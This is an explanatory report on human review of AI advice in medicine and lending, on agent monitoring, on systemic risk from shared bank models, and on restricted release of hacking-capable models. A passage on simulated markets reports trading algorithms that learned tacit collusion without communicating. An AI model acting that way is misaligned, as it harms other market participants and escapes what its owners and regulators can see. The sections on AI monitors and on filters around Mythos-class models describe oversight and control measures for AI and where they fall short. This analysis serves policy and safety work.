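Researchers have tested human review by deliberately giving doctors bad AI advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors each worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's real recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

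The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did make that comparison. Correct advice made participants much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating, which was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.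 Scepticism about AI does not seem to prevent such errors either. In one of the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians, whatever their general view of AI, gave more of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as sensitive to it.

*From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the image had influenced the AI did not significantly reduce this loss, although vendors often suggest that explanations and source links will let reviewers catch mistakes.

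Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested source links by having 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then see a language model's answer with its sources, judge whether the sources supported it, and answer again. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

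Doctors gave up right answers more often when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one. Doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may simply have been harder. Still, a loan officer who opens a link and finds a real document could be reassured too easily.

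People also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The trial used written cases rather than patients. But if a similar gap existed in lending, a rule that the loan officer always decides would prevent some of the model's mistakes while adding some of the officer's own.

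### Why a better model can weaken the reviewer

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong much more often than a product on sale should be. A doctor who sees three bad recommendations out of six can easily become suspicious. People pay less attention when errors are rare, as Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 by having volunteers search simulated baggage X-rays for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did.

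Suppose a loan officer catches 90% of the agent's errors when errors are common and 50% when they are rare. The table shows what happens over 10,000 applications as the bank moves to better models.

| Agent's error rate | Errors made | Share the officer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 4%, and the officer's attention has lapsed | 400 | 50% | 200 |
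| 1% | 100 | 50% | 50 |

The 4% model makes 60% fewer errors than the original, but twice as many reach applicants. Because the officer now misses 50% of errors instead of 10%, the new model must make less than a fifth as many errors as the original before applicants are better off. The 1% model meets this condition, but its tenfold reduction in errors only halves the number that reach applicants. A bank that multiplied the 1% error rate by the officer's old 10% miss rate would expect 10 errors to reach applicants, when the true number was 50.

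In practice, the officer's attention would probably decline gradually, so the worst case may be milder than this. But better models tend to eliminate the obvious mistakes first. The remaining errors are rarer but also harder to spot, so even a fully alert officer would catch a smaller share of them.

### Do reviewers lose their skills?

A reviewer who seldom does the work unaided may lose the ability to do it, which is known as deskilling. A deskilled bank officer would be worse at spotting bad recommendations and at running the manual procedure during an outage.

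The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight growths in late 2021, on some days but not others. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

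A drop of that size is unlikely to be chance, but AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) notes the missing data and says the statistical adjustments may not have removed differences between the two groups of patients.

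Two other studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the period and 27.2% after it. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in the Polish study may be temporary, since that study measured doctors' unaided work while they were still using AI on other days.

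That explanation is plausible, but *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) counts against it. It covered a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, and detection didn't decline in the rooms without AI. Together, the studies don't establish that AI erodes doctors' skills. They also concern a tool that only marks spots on a screen while the doctor performs the examination. A loan agent that reads the file and drafts the memo takes over much more of the officer's work, so the officer gets less practice. A bank could check for deskilling by having officers assess some applications without the agent each month and tracking their accuracy.

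### Green's objection, and a reply

Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies. They assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green finds that most of the evidence, including studies of judges, police and welfare staff, suggests they can't. The policies still make it acceptable to adopt an algorithm that nobody would trust on its own. They give the public a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the front-line reviewer gets blamed instead of the vendor that built the algorithm or the agency that chose it.

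Green would therefore have an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Green also told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, as quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

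Green studied government, but his argument applies fairly well to lending. In a 2019 experiment, Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict loan repayment with an algorithm's help. The participants couldn't judge the algorithm's accuracy and didn't adjust their reliance on it to match its performance. Trained loan officers might do better. But a bank has a weak incentive to look for wrongful refusals, because it loses money on bad loans it approves and seldom learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid.

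The main reply to Green is that firms can design review better and measure whether it works. For example, having reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Explanations can also help, but only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A bank's agent could show the relevant line of the payslip next to the income it extracted, instead of writing a paragraph about why the income seems right.

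A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested another design. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement is encouraging, but if all three rating models missed the same error, the light would show green for a wrong answer and make the doctor more confident in it.

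The Financial Stability Board suggests tracking how often staff override the AI and investigating those who always approve its recommendations. Over a few weeks, however, override rates may not distinguish a perfect reviewer from one who approves everything without reading. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the perfect reviewer still approves 99% of its recommendations and has about a 13% chance of finding nothing to override in 200 files (0.99^200).

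Planting known errors shows more clearly how many a reviewer catches. Airport security already does this with software that adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a bank plants 100 faulty recommendations and the officer catches 90, the true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%. If it plants only 20 and the officer catches 18, the range is 70% to 97%, so the bank needs to plant enough errors to get a useful estimate.

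Planting errors can also keep reviewers alert. In the earlier example, the model with a 1% error rate makes 100 errors in 10,000 applications. If the bank adds 1,000 faulty files, errors make up 10% of what the officer sees, and her catch rate might return to 90%. Only 10 real errors would then get through instead of 50, though she would have 10% more files to review. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, or the officer will only learn to spot the planted ones. The bank must also remove the planted files before anyone acts on them.

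This reply answers Green only if the firm measures how well its reviewers perform, and the rules rarely require that. For example, the EU AI Act's oversight duty sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Green and the defenders of human review could agree on most of the methods above, but they disagree about what should happen when nobody has tested the reviewers. Most current rules still let the firm deploy the system, whereas Green would require the reviewers to be tested first.

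### When agents act faster than people can check

All of this assumes that a person sees each decision before it takes effect. Suppose the loan agent handles 500 applications a day and takes 20 steps on each, such as opening a document or querying the credit bureau. Checking all 10,000 steps at a minute each would take about 167 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people, which would leave the bank no reason to buy the agent.

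The Financial Stability Board describes several looser arrangements. Under "human-on-the-loop" oversight, a person steps in only when something triggers an alert, such as a low confidence score. This saves a lot of work, but it misses errors that the agent makes with high confidence. Other AI systems can also monitor the agent continuously and pass suspicious actions to staff. These monitors can keep up with the agent, but one built on the same model may overlook the same problems. The Board says that the firm and its staff remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

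Random checks remain useful when the agent works at high speed, mainly for finding repeated errors. An officer who examines 100 of the 10,000 steps each day will miss nearly every isolated mistake. But if the agent has begun to misread every payslip from one large employer, the officer will probably notice within days, so the checks protect future applicants better than current ones.

The bank can delay actions that can't be reversed. A kill switch stops an agent only after somebody notices a problem. If an agent sends 20 payments a minute and a supervisor takes half an hour to react, 600 payments will already have gone out, unless the bank holds each one for an hour first. The bank would also want a daily limit on the total the agent can send, because a requirement for human approval above a certain amount is easy to get around by splitting one large payment into many small ones.

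The Board also lists appeals by customers as a form of oversight. A refused applicant has independent knowledge of her own income and plenty of time and motivation to find the mistake, all of which the loan officer often lacks. But she can only challenge an error she can see, so she needs an accurate reason for the refusal. Appeals also find only the errors that hurt applicants, since someone whose income the agent overstated has little reason to complain about getting the loan.

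## If every deployment is safer, is the whole system safer?

A bank can measure its loan agent's error rate, attack the safeguards and plant faulty recommendations to see how many its officers catch. These tests provide evidence about that bank alone. Supervisors must also consider what happens when dozens of banks install similar agents within a few years, because safer banks do not necessarily make a safer banking system. The Financial Stability Board assumed that they do in its June 2026 consultation report, writing that at the level of the whole financial system, "responsible AI adoption reduces the risks to financial stability".

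For a workshop on AI, Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, described a stable financial system as one that keeps providing critical services in good times and bad, and absorbs shocks instead of amplifying them. By this definition, a system in which banks rarely fail can still be unstable if they tend to fail together.

### The case for the claim

Bank failures spread because a collapsing bank defaults on what it owes other banks, sells assets they also hold and frightens their depositors. Anything that makes a bank less likely to collapse therefore makes a crisis less likely to start that way.

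Suppose ten banks each use their own lending model, and each model has a 2% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. A model fails if it goes wrong badly enough to stop the bank lending or cost it much of its capital. At least one of the ten will fail in 18% of years. If every bank halves its failure rate to 1%, that figure drops below 10%, and the chance that five or more fail in the same year falls about thirtyfold. So if failures are independent, making each model safer also makes the whole system safer, and the chance of many models failing together falls fastest.

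Banks can also protect each other. Criminals move stolen money through "mule" accounts, often at a different bank from the victim's, so a bank that finds these accounts helps other banks' customers. The Financial Stability Board describes a digital bank whose system compares the faces and backgrounds in customers' identity photos to find people who control several such accounts. AI can detect an intruder in a bank's network faster than human analysts can, perhaps before the intruder reaches the payment systems that connect the bank to others.

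Refusing to adopt AI also carries risks, since a bank's old fraud checks may catch less fraud as criminals start using AI. In its response to the consultation, even the group Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, praised the Board for making this point.

### The evidence behind the sentence

The Board cites no study for its claim about the whole system. It also leaves "responsible AI adoption" out of its glossary, as Better Markets pointed out. If adoption counts as responsible only when it keeps systemic risk down, the claim is true by definition, and a supervisor learns nothing from it about any particular set of banks.

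The Financial Stability Board does offer case studies of individual firms. In one, a large international bank built an agent that looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to block them, which human analysts must approve. The agent helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year from a year earlier. That is encouraging, but the case study includes no comparison with similar banks, and some fraudsters may have moved to banks with weaker defences. Card fraud also rarely threatens a large bank's survival, so even a real 20% drop would do little to prevent a banking crisis.

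Other case studies measure how quickly an insurer can prepare a quote or how long a bank's managers spend preparing for client meetings. They are reasonable evidence that AI can help a firm, but none of them measures an effect on other firms. Better Markets complained that nearly all of them are success stories. The exception is a bank that decided not to deploy a model that performed poorly. Readers therefore can't use these cases to work out how often adoption goes badly.

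The Board itself warns in the same report that reliance on common models, data or infrastructure could make firms behave alike and worsen a market panic. Better Markets asked the Board to state explicitly that good practice at each firm is necessary but not sufficient, because no firm can see these risks by looking only at itself.

### Ten banks and one model

Suppose ten banks use separate models that each fail independently in 2% of years. The chance that five or more models fail in the same year is about 7 in 10 million. If all ten banks switch to one shared model that fails in only 1% of years, each bank halves its own risk of model failure, and its validators can truthfully report an improvement. But the shared model fails at all ten banks at once, so a year in which five or more banks have a model failure becomes more than 13,000 times as likely.

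In practice, banks that share a model still differ in their data, instructions and controls, so many faults will affect only one of them. Engineers dealt with a similar problem in nuclear plants, where a flood or a repeated maintenance mistake could disable several backup pumps at once. Their beta-factor model divides each unit's failure rate, *p*, into two parts. A fraction β of failures comes from causes that disable every unit together, and the rest strike units independently. For ten banks, the chance of five or more failures in a year is then roughly

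*P* ≈ β*p* + 252 × [(1 − β)*p*]^5

The 252 is the number of ways to pick five banks out of ten. If *p* is 1% and β is 10%, the shared part contributes 0.001, or one year in a thousand. The independent part contributes about 0.000000015, which is more than 60,000 times smaller, because it requires five separate failures to coincide and their small probabilities multiply. The shared part requires only one fault.

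| Arrangement | Each bank's failure rate | Years with at least one failure | Years with five or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate models | 2% | 18% | 7 in 10 million |
| Ten separate, safer models | 1% | 9.6% | 2 in 100 million |
| Safer models, 10% of failures shared | 1% | 8.7% | 1 in 1,000 |
| One safer model for all | 1% | 1% | 1 in 100 |

The safer models would leave the risk of mass failure no higher than it was with ten independent models only if no more than about 1 in 14,000 of their failures were shared. For duplicated safety hardware, engineers typically assume that between 1% and 10% of failures are shared, and they work hard to keep the fraction that low.

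Over 20 years, the ten separate models would produce about four failures, while the single shared model would have an 82% chance of producing none. A supervisor who compared the two records would probably conclude that the shared model was much safer, which would be correct for any individual bank but misleading about the system as a whole.

### What would weaken the result

The comparison makes the old arrangement look safer than it was because it treats the separate models as fully independent. Real banks lend in the same economy, buy data from the same credit bureaus and hire from the same consultancies. If 10% of the old models' failures were already shared, the chance of a mass failure would have been about 0.2% a year. Moving all ten banks to the single model would make a mass failure five times as likely, rather than 13,000 times as likely.

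More generally, once a noticeable share of failures is common to all the banks, the chance of a mass failure is close to β*p*, the shared fraction times each bank's failure rate. Halving the failure rate therefore makes the system safer if the shared fraction less than doubles, and more dangerous if it more than doubles. To judge whether safeguarded AI reduces systemic risk, we need both numbers, but vendors' and banks' tests measure at best the failure rate.

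The result also depends on how much worse it is for banks to fail together. The shared model halves the average number of failures, from 0.2 a year to 0.1, so it would be the better choice if ten failures in one year did ten times as much damage as one. But when a bank stops lending, its customers can go elsewhere only if other banks are still lending. If the damage grew with the square of the number of failed banks, the average annual damage would be about four times as high with the shared model.

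Working fallbacks make an even bigger difference. Suppose every bank keeps a manual procedure that works 90% of the time, independently of the others. When the shared model fails, most of the banks carry on, and five or more stop in only about 1.6 years in 100,000. If the procedures decay until they work only half the time, the figure rises to about 6 years in 1,000, most of the way back to the figure with no fallback. If all ten banks rely on the same second vendor as their fallback, it may also be unable to serve them all at once.

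### How alike are different vendors' models?

Banks could try to lower the shared fraction by buying from different vendors. That works only if the vendors' models make different mistakes, and researchers have found that different models often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, choosing randomly among the wrong ones would produce 33% agreement. Agreement was higher among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, even those from different developers. This could partly reflect the questions, since some wrong answers are closer to the truth and a good model is more likely to pick them. But if the pattern also holds for lending, better models would lower each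 bank's failure rate while raising the fraction of failures that banks share.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by three models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions about future events. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made little difference. At the average correlation of 0.77, averaging the three forecasts is about as useful as consulting 1.2 independent forecasters (3 ÷ [1 + 2 × 0.77]), so a bank would gain little by adding a second and third model.

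The paper contrasts these figures with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions. When an event surprises everybody, their errors all point the same way, so the correlation between people might have been well above 0.3 on these questions. The models are also older than those on sale today. Neither study measures β directly, because two models can share many small errors without ever failing badly in the same week.

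### Harm from an accurate shared model

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off even if it is more accurate than what it replaces and nothing malfunctions. They considered firms that hire from the same pool of candidates, where each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiters or an algorithm that its rival can also use.

The effect appears with only two firms, which choose in random order from three candidates and care only about hiring the best one. Suppose each firm's recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (These figures assume that a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order.) Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both switch, the chance that neither hires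 the best candidate rises from 11.6% to 12.7%. If the algorithm ranks her last, both firms pass her over, whereas with separate recruiters, the second firm may still hire her when the first does not.

The loss is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In this example, sharing the algorithm is better once it ranks the best candidate first more than about 62% of the time. So monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many firms, is harmful when the gain in accuracy is too small to make up for the lost second opinion.

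Borrowers can be worse off even when every bank makes fewer mistakes, if the banks all use the same model. Suppose each of five banks wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants, independently of the others. A creditworthy applicant who applies to all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being refused by all of them. If the banks instead share a model that wrongly refuses only 5%, each bank makes half as many wrongful refusals, but that chance rises to 1 in 20.

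A shared model that approves too many loans is worse for the stability of the banks than one that approves too few. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. If the models all underestimate the danger of lending against office buildings, the banks will lend too much against them at the same time and take their losses together. Ordinary validation may not reveal the problem until prices fall, as with a scorecard built on years of rising house prices.

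### When no model fails

All these calculations count mistakes, but agents could also cause a crisis while doing exactly what their owners want. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, made this point in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee thinks widespread use of autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond.

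Suppose a bank holds enough cash and easily sold assets to repay 15% of its deposits. If worried customers withdraw 2% a day, the bank has about a week to raise money or arrange help from the central bank. If customers have let AI agents move their savings, and the agents all read the same bad news at nine in the morning, they could withdraw 20% before lunch, even though each agent has protected its owner well. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day using ordinary phones and computers, so agents would speed up withdrawals that are already fast.

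Markets have a similar problem when many traders sell at once. Better Markets cites a crash in cryptocurrency prices in October 2025, in which simultaneous automated selling led to about $19.3 billion of forced liquidations, with no single company responsible. The crash is good evidence that fast, similar reactions can amplify each other, but we can learn little from it about high-capability AI, because exchanges typically carry out such liquidations with simple rules that sell a borrower's holdings when prices fall too far.

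### Experiments with AI traders

In a 2025 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied collusion by putting trading algorithms in a simulated market. The algorithms learned by trial and error and could not communicate, yet they learned to hold back from competing with one another. This raised their profits and made prices less informative.

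The researchers found two ways this could happen. In some markets, the algorithms learned to retaliate when the price suggested that a rival had traded too aggressively. In others, they shared a flaw in how they learned. They gave up on aggressive trading too soon after a few bad results, so they all ended up trading cautiously. A vendor could not prevent this by training its model to refuse requests to fix prices, because nobody makes such a request. But the algorithms were much simpler than a language model and had a very long time to learn, so it is unclear how readily today's agents would do the same in a real market.

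Research on herding is more favourable to AI. In 2025, Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee ran a classic trading experiment with language models as participants. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier participants did. People often ignore their own clue and follow the crowd. The models relied more on their own clues, which suggests that AI advice could reduce some kinds of bubble. However, the researchers could get the models to herd by telling them to maximise profit in situations where herding was profitable.

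The experiment gives each trader a different clue. Ten funds that use the same model to read the same central bank announcement can end up making the same trade without copying each other. The models' independence from the crowd would help only if the funds had different information or interpreted the same information differently.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, is concerned that AI agents could amplify volatility by reacting in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, said in November that trading agents might collude and make it harder for others to buy and sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

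These are warnings about the future. In April the committee concluded that firms weren't yet using advanced AI such as agents in ways that would threaten the system, and in November it still considered their use in critical functions limited. Business Quarter reports that, in a survey the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of the firms that completed it in full used agents to support human decisions. About 46% had agents that could take actions within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had any with broad autonomy.

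The Bank of England is also running tests. After a parliamentary committee accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach, it replied that it was using scenario analysis and simulations, focusing on herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In Project Logos, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, put AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Such tests can reveal how agents might destabilise a market, but they can't prove that agents won't, because a simulation contains only the kinds of trader and trading rule its designers included.

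### Two failures from 2024

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how much damage one supplier's failure can do, though AI didn't cause it. On 19 July the security company sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed procedures and some banks' services went down. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers couldn't restart without hands-on repair, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next five days.

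Those customers had bought CrowdStrike's software to make themselves safer, and it probably did reduce each company's risk of a successful attack. The update went out quickly because security software has to keep up with new threats. AI vendors offer the same speed when they say they can update every customer's filters on the same day. A faulty filter that blocked every document containing a bank account number would reach them all just as quickly.

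Change Healthcare, which processes about 15 billion US health care transactions a year, shut down its systems in February 2024 after a ransomware attack. The attackers had used stolen login details to get into a remote-access service that didn't require a second form of identification. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial harm and 74% said the attack had directly affected patient care. Hospitals that relied on the company couldn't get their claims paid, even if their own security was excellent.

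Both cases are strong evidence that concentration can turn one company's fault into a problem for a whole sector. They don't show that AI will make concentration worse, since hospitals could in principle buy AI from more suppliers than they had for billing. But few companies can afford to develop frontier models, and switching can take months of validation. The closest precedent is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, which cut off every customer for nearly three weeks. It did much less damage than either case, probably because the model had been on sale for only three days and few essential services depended on it.

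Banks may also be exposed to the AI industry through its debt. The Bank of England estimates that large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of bonds to pay for AI in 2026, about 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies (Morningstar, 2026, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*). Safeguards built into a model have no effect on the risk that a bank loses money on these bonds just as its AI vendor cuts capacity or raises prices, which could happen if the AI boom ended badly.

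### Opacity and misplaced trust

In December 2025 the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, published a report on AI by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues. The report compares the features of AI with the usual ingredients of a financial crisis, such as high debt, common exposures and promises to repay depositors faster than a bank can sell its assets. It identifies five features that could make a crisis worse: a small number of suppliers, similar models, speed, difficulty in monitoring, and excessive trust. It explains how each could do harm but doesn't estimate how likely that harm is.

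Difficulty in monitoring matters because a supervisor can't limit a dependence it doesn't know about. Cecchetti and colleagues compare the problem to the insurer AIG, which in 2008 turned out to have made far more promises than the banks relying on it had realised. A small bank might buy its loan agent from one software company and its fraud checks from another without knowing that both run on the same vendor's model. Its records would list two separate suppliers, but an outage of the shared model would stop both systems.

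Many public authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these weaknesses in late 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025). BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* notes that the Financial Stability Board had called for better data on AI use a year earlier. Until supervisors know which firms depend on which models, they can't reliably estimate the shared fraction β for a real banking system.

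Safeguards can encourage too much trust. A bank that sees a vendor's filters catch attack after attack may reasonably give its agent more authority, cut the number of reviewers and stop rehearsing the manual procedure. Each change looks safe at the time because the agent is performing well, but together the changes make a failure more damaging and weaken the fallbacks that would have kept most of the banks open.

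Compliance could also push banks towards the same supplier. A bank needs test results, change notices and other evidence from its vendor, and only a few vendors may be able to provide them in a form that satisfies a supervisor. If so, careful banks will tend to choose those vendors, and rules that improve each bank's choice will also make more banks depend on the same few companies. No study has measured this effect for AI, though large auditors and cloud companies have benefited from a similar one.

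Trust can also vanish quickly. Cecchetti and colleagues note that people tend to abandon algorithms soon after seeing them make a mistake. If one bank announced a serious loss from a popular lending model, other banks might switch it off the same week, even if it worked well for them. Lending could then shrink across the country because of a fault that affected only one bank.

For most of these problems, Cecchetti and colleagues think regulators can probably adjust the tools they already have. Banks might need to hold more cash to survive faster withdrawals, and exchanges might need to widen their use of circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. But the researchers think dependence on a few suppliers and similar models may require more fundamental changes. These proposals limit the damage when many agents act alike, without making any individual agent more accurate.

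### Can a shared model be fixed once for everyone?

Defenders of shared models reply that a common fault is easier to find and repair than ten separate ones. Suppose each bank has a 20% chance of noticing a particular fault in any month. A bank with its own model will probably take several months to find it. If ten banks share the model and look independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one notices in the first month (1 − 0.8^10), and the vendor can then correct the model for all of them. This could greatly shorten customers' exposure to a fault.

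The benefit depends on the bank telling the vendor about a problem, and on the vendor telling the other banks. Banks have reasons to keep quiet if the problem might embarrass them or draw their supervisor's attention. The benefit also depends on whether a correction can undo the damage. CrowdStrike released its fix in little more than an hour, but its customers still needed days to recover. If a lending model has approved thousands of bad mortgages, a corrected version will stop the bank making more of them but won't get its money back.

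Vendors can reduce the danger by releasing updates in stages, as CrowdStrike promised to do after its failure. If one bank in ten receives a new filter first and it blocks every payslip, the other nine avoid the fault. Staged release works well against faults that appear within hours, but it can't do much about a model that misjudges a type of borrower, because the first defaults may come a year or more after every bank has installed it.

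### Could AI make decisions more varied?

Banks that buy the same model can still make different decisions, because each can supply its own data, write its own lending policy and set its own limits. The present system is also far from diverse, since most large US lenders use FICO credit scores. Cecchetti and colleagues compare relying on a few AI models to relying on the existing scoring models. A bank that replaced a standard score with an agent that studied an applicant's cash flow might therefore disagree with its competitors more often than it does now.

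The case studies offer some support for this. The Financial Stability Board reports that several banks have combined AI with unconventional data, such as payment behaviour, and says this may extend credit to people who wouldn't qualify under traditional methods. If some banks lend to these applicants while others still refuse them, the banks' mistakes will overlap less. The effect would fade if every bank bought the same new data and drew the same conclusions from it.

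Researchers could measure whether AI raises or lowers the shared fraction. A supervisor could send the same few thousand past applications through ten banks' systems, before and after each bank adopts an agent, and count how often several banks misjudge the same borrower. It should test the complete systems, because the banks' own instructions and controls might offset some of the similarity between the underlying models, or add to it if the same consultancy wrote them for every bank.

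## Do limits on the most capable models protect banks, hospitals and utilities from attack?

Safeguards might also lower systemic risk by keeping criminals from using the most capable models. This would protect even a hospital that had never bought any AI. The vendor withholds a model's hacking ability from the public but gives defenders access to it, so they can find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers discover them. The largest trial of this idea began in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

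### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. The company gave it to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing but did not release it to the public. Anthropic said AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start. Most of the launch partners it lists were technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and JPMorganChase was the only bank.

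The AI Security Institute independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, especially in multi-stage simulated attacks. However, Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain, and it published more detail about these projects.

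| Severe flaws in open-source software, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, real and severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 14% of the severe flaws reported to them. Counting flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, puts the figure at 97 out of 1,596, or 6%. These numbers are early, since developers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and they may miss fixes that developers didn't announce. But Anthropic reports that some maintainers asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. It says a severe flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, but the true average will be longer if that figure covers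 only flaws already fixed.

Companies that control their own code moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. So the head start seems to work best where one organisation can write the fix and send it straight to users.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the project, including some from power, water and health care, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with filters that pass suspected hacking requests to a weaker model, and kept a less restricted version, Mythos 5, for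 vetted partners. Keeping the models' hacking abilities from attackers then depended on the filters as well as on vetting users.

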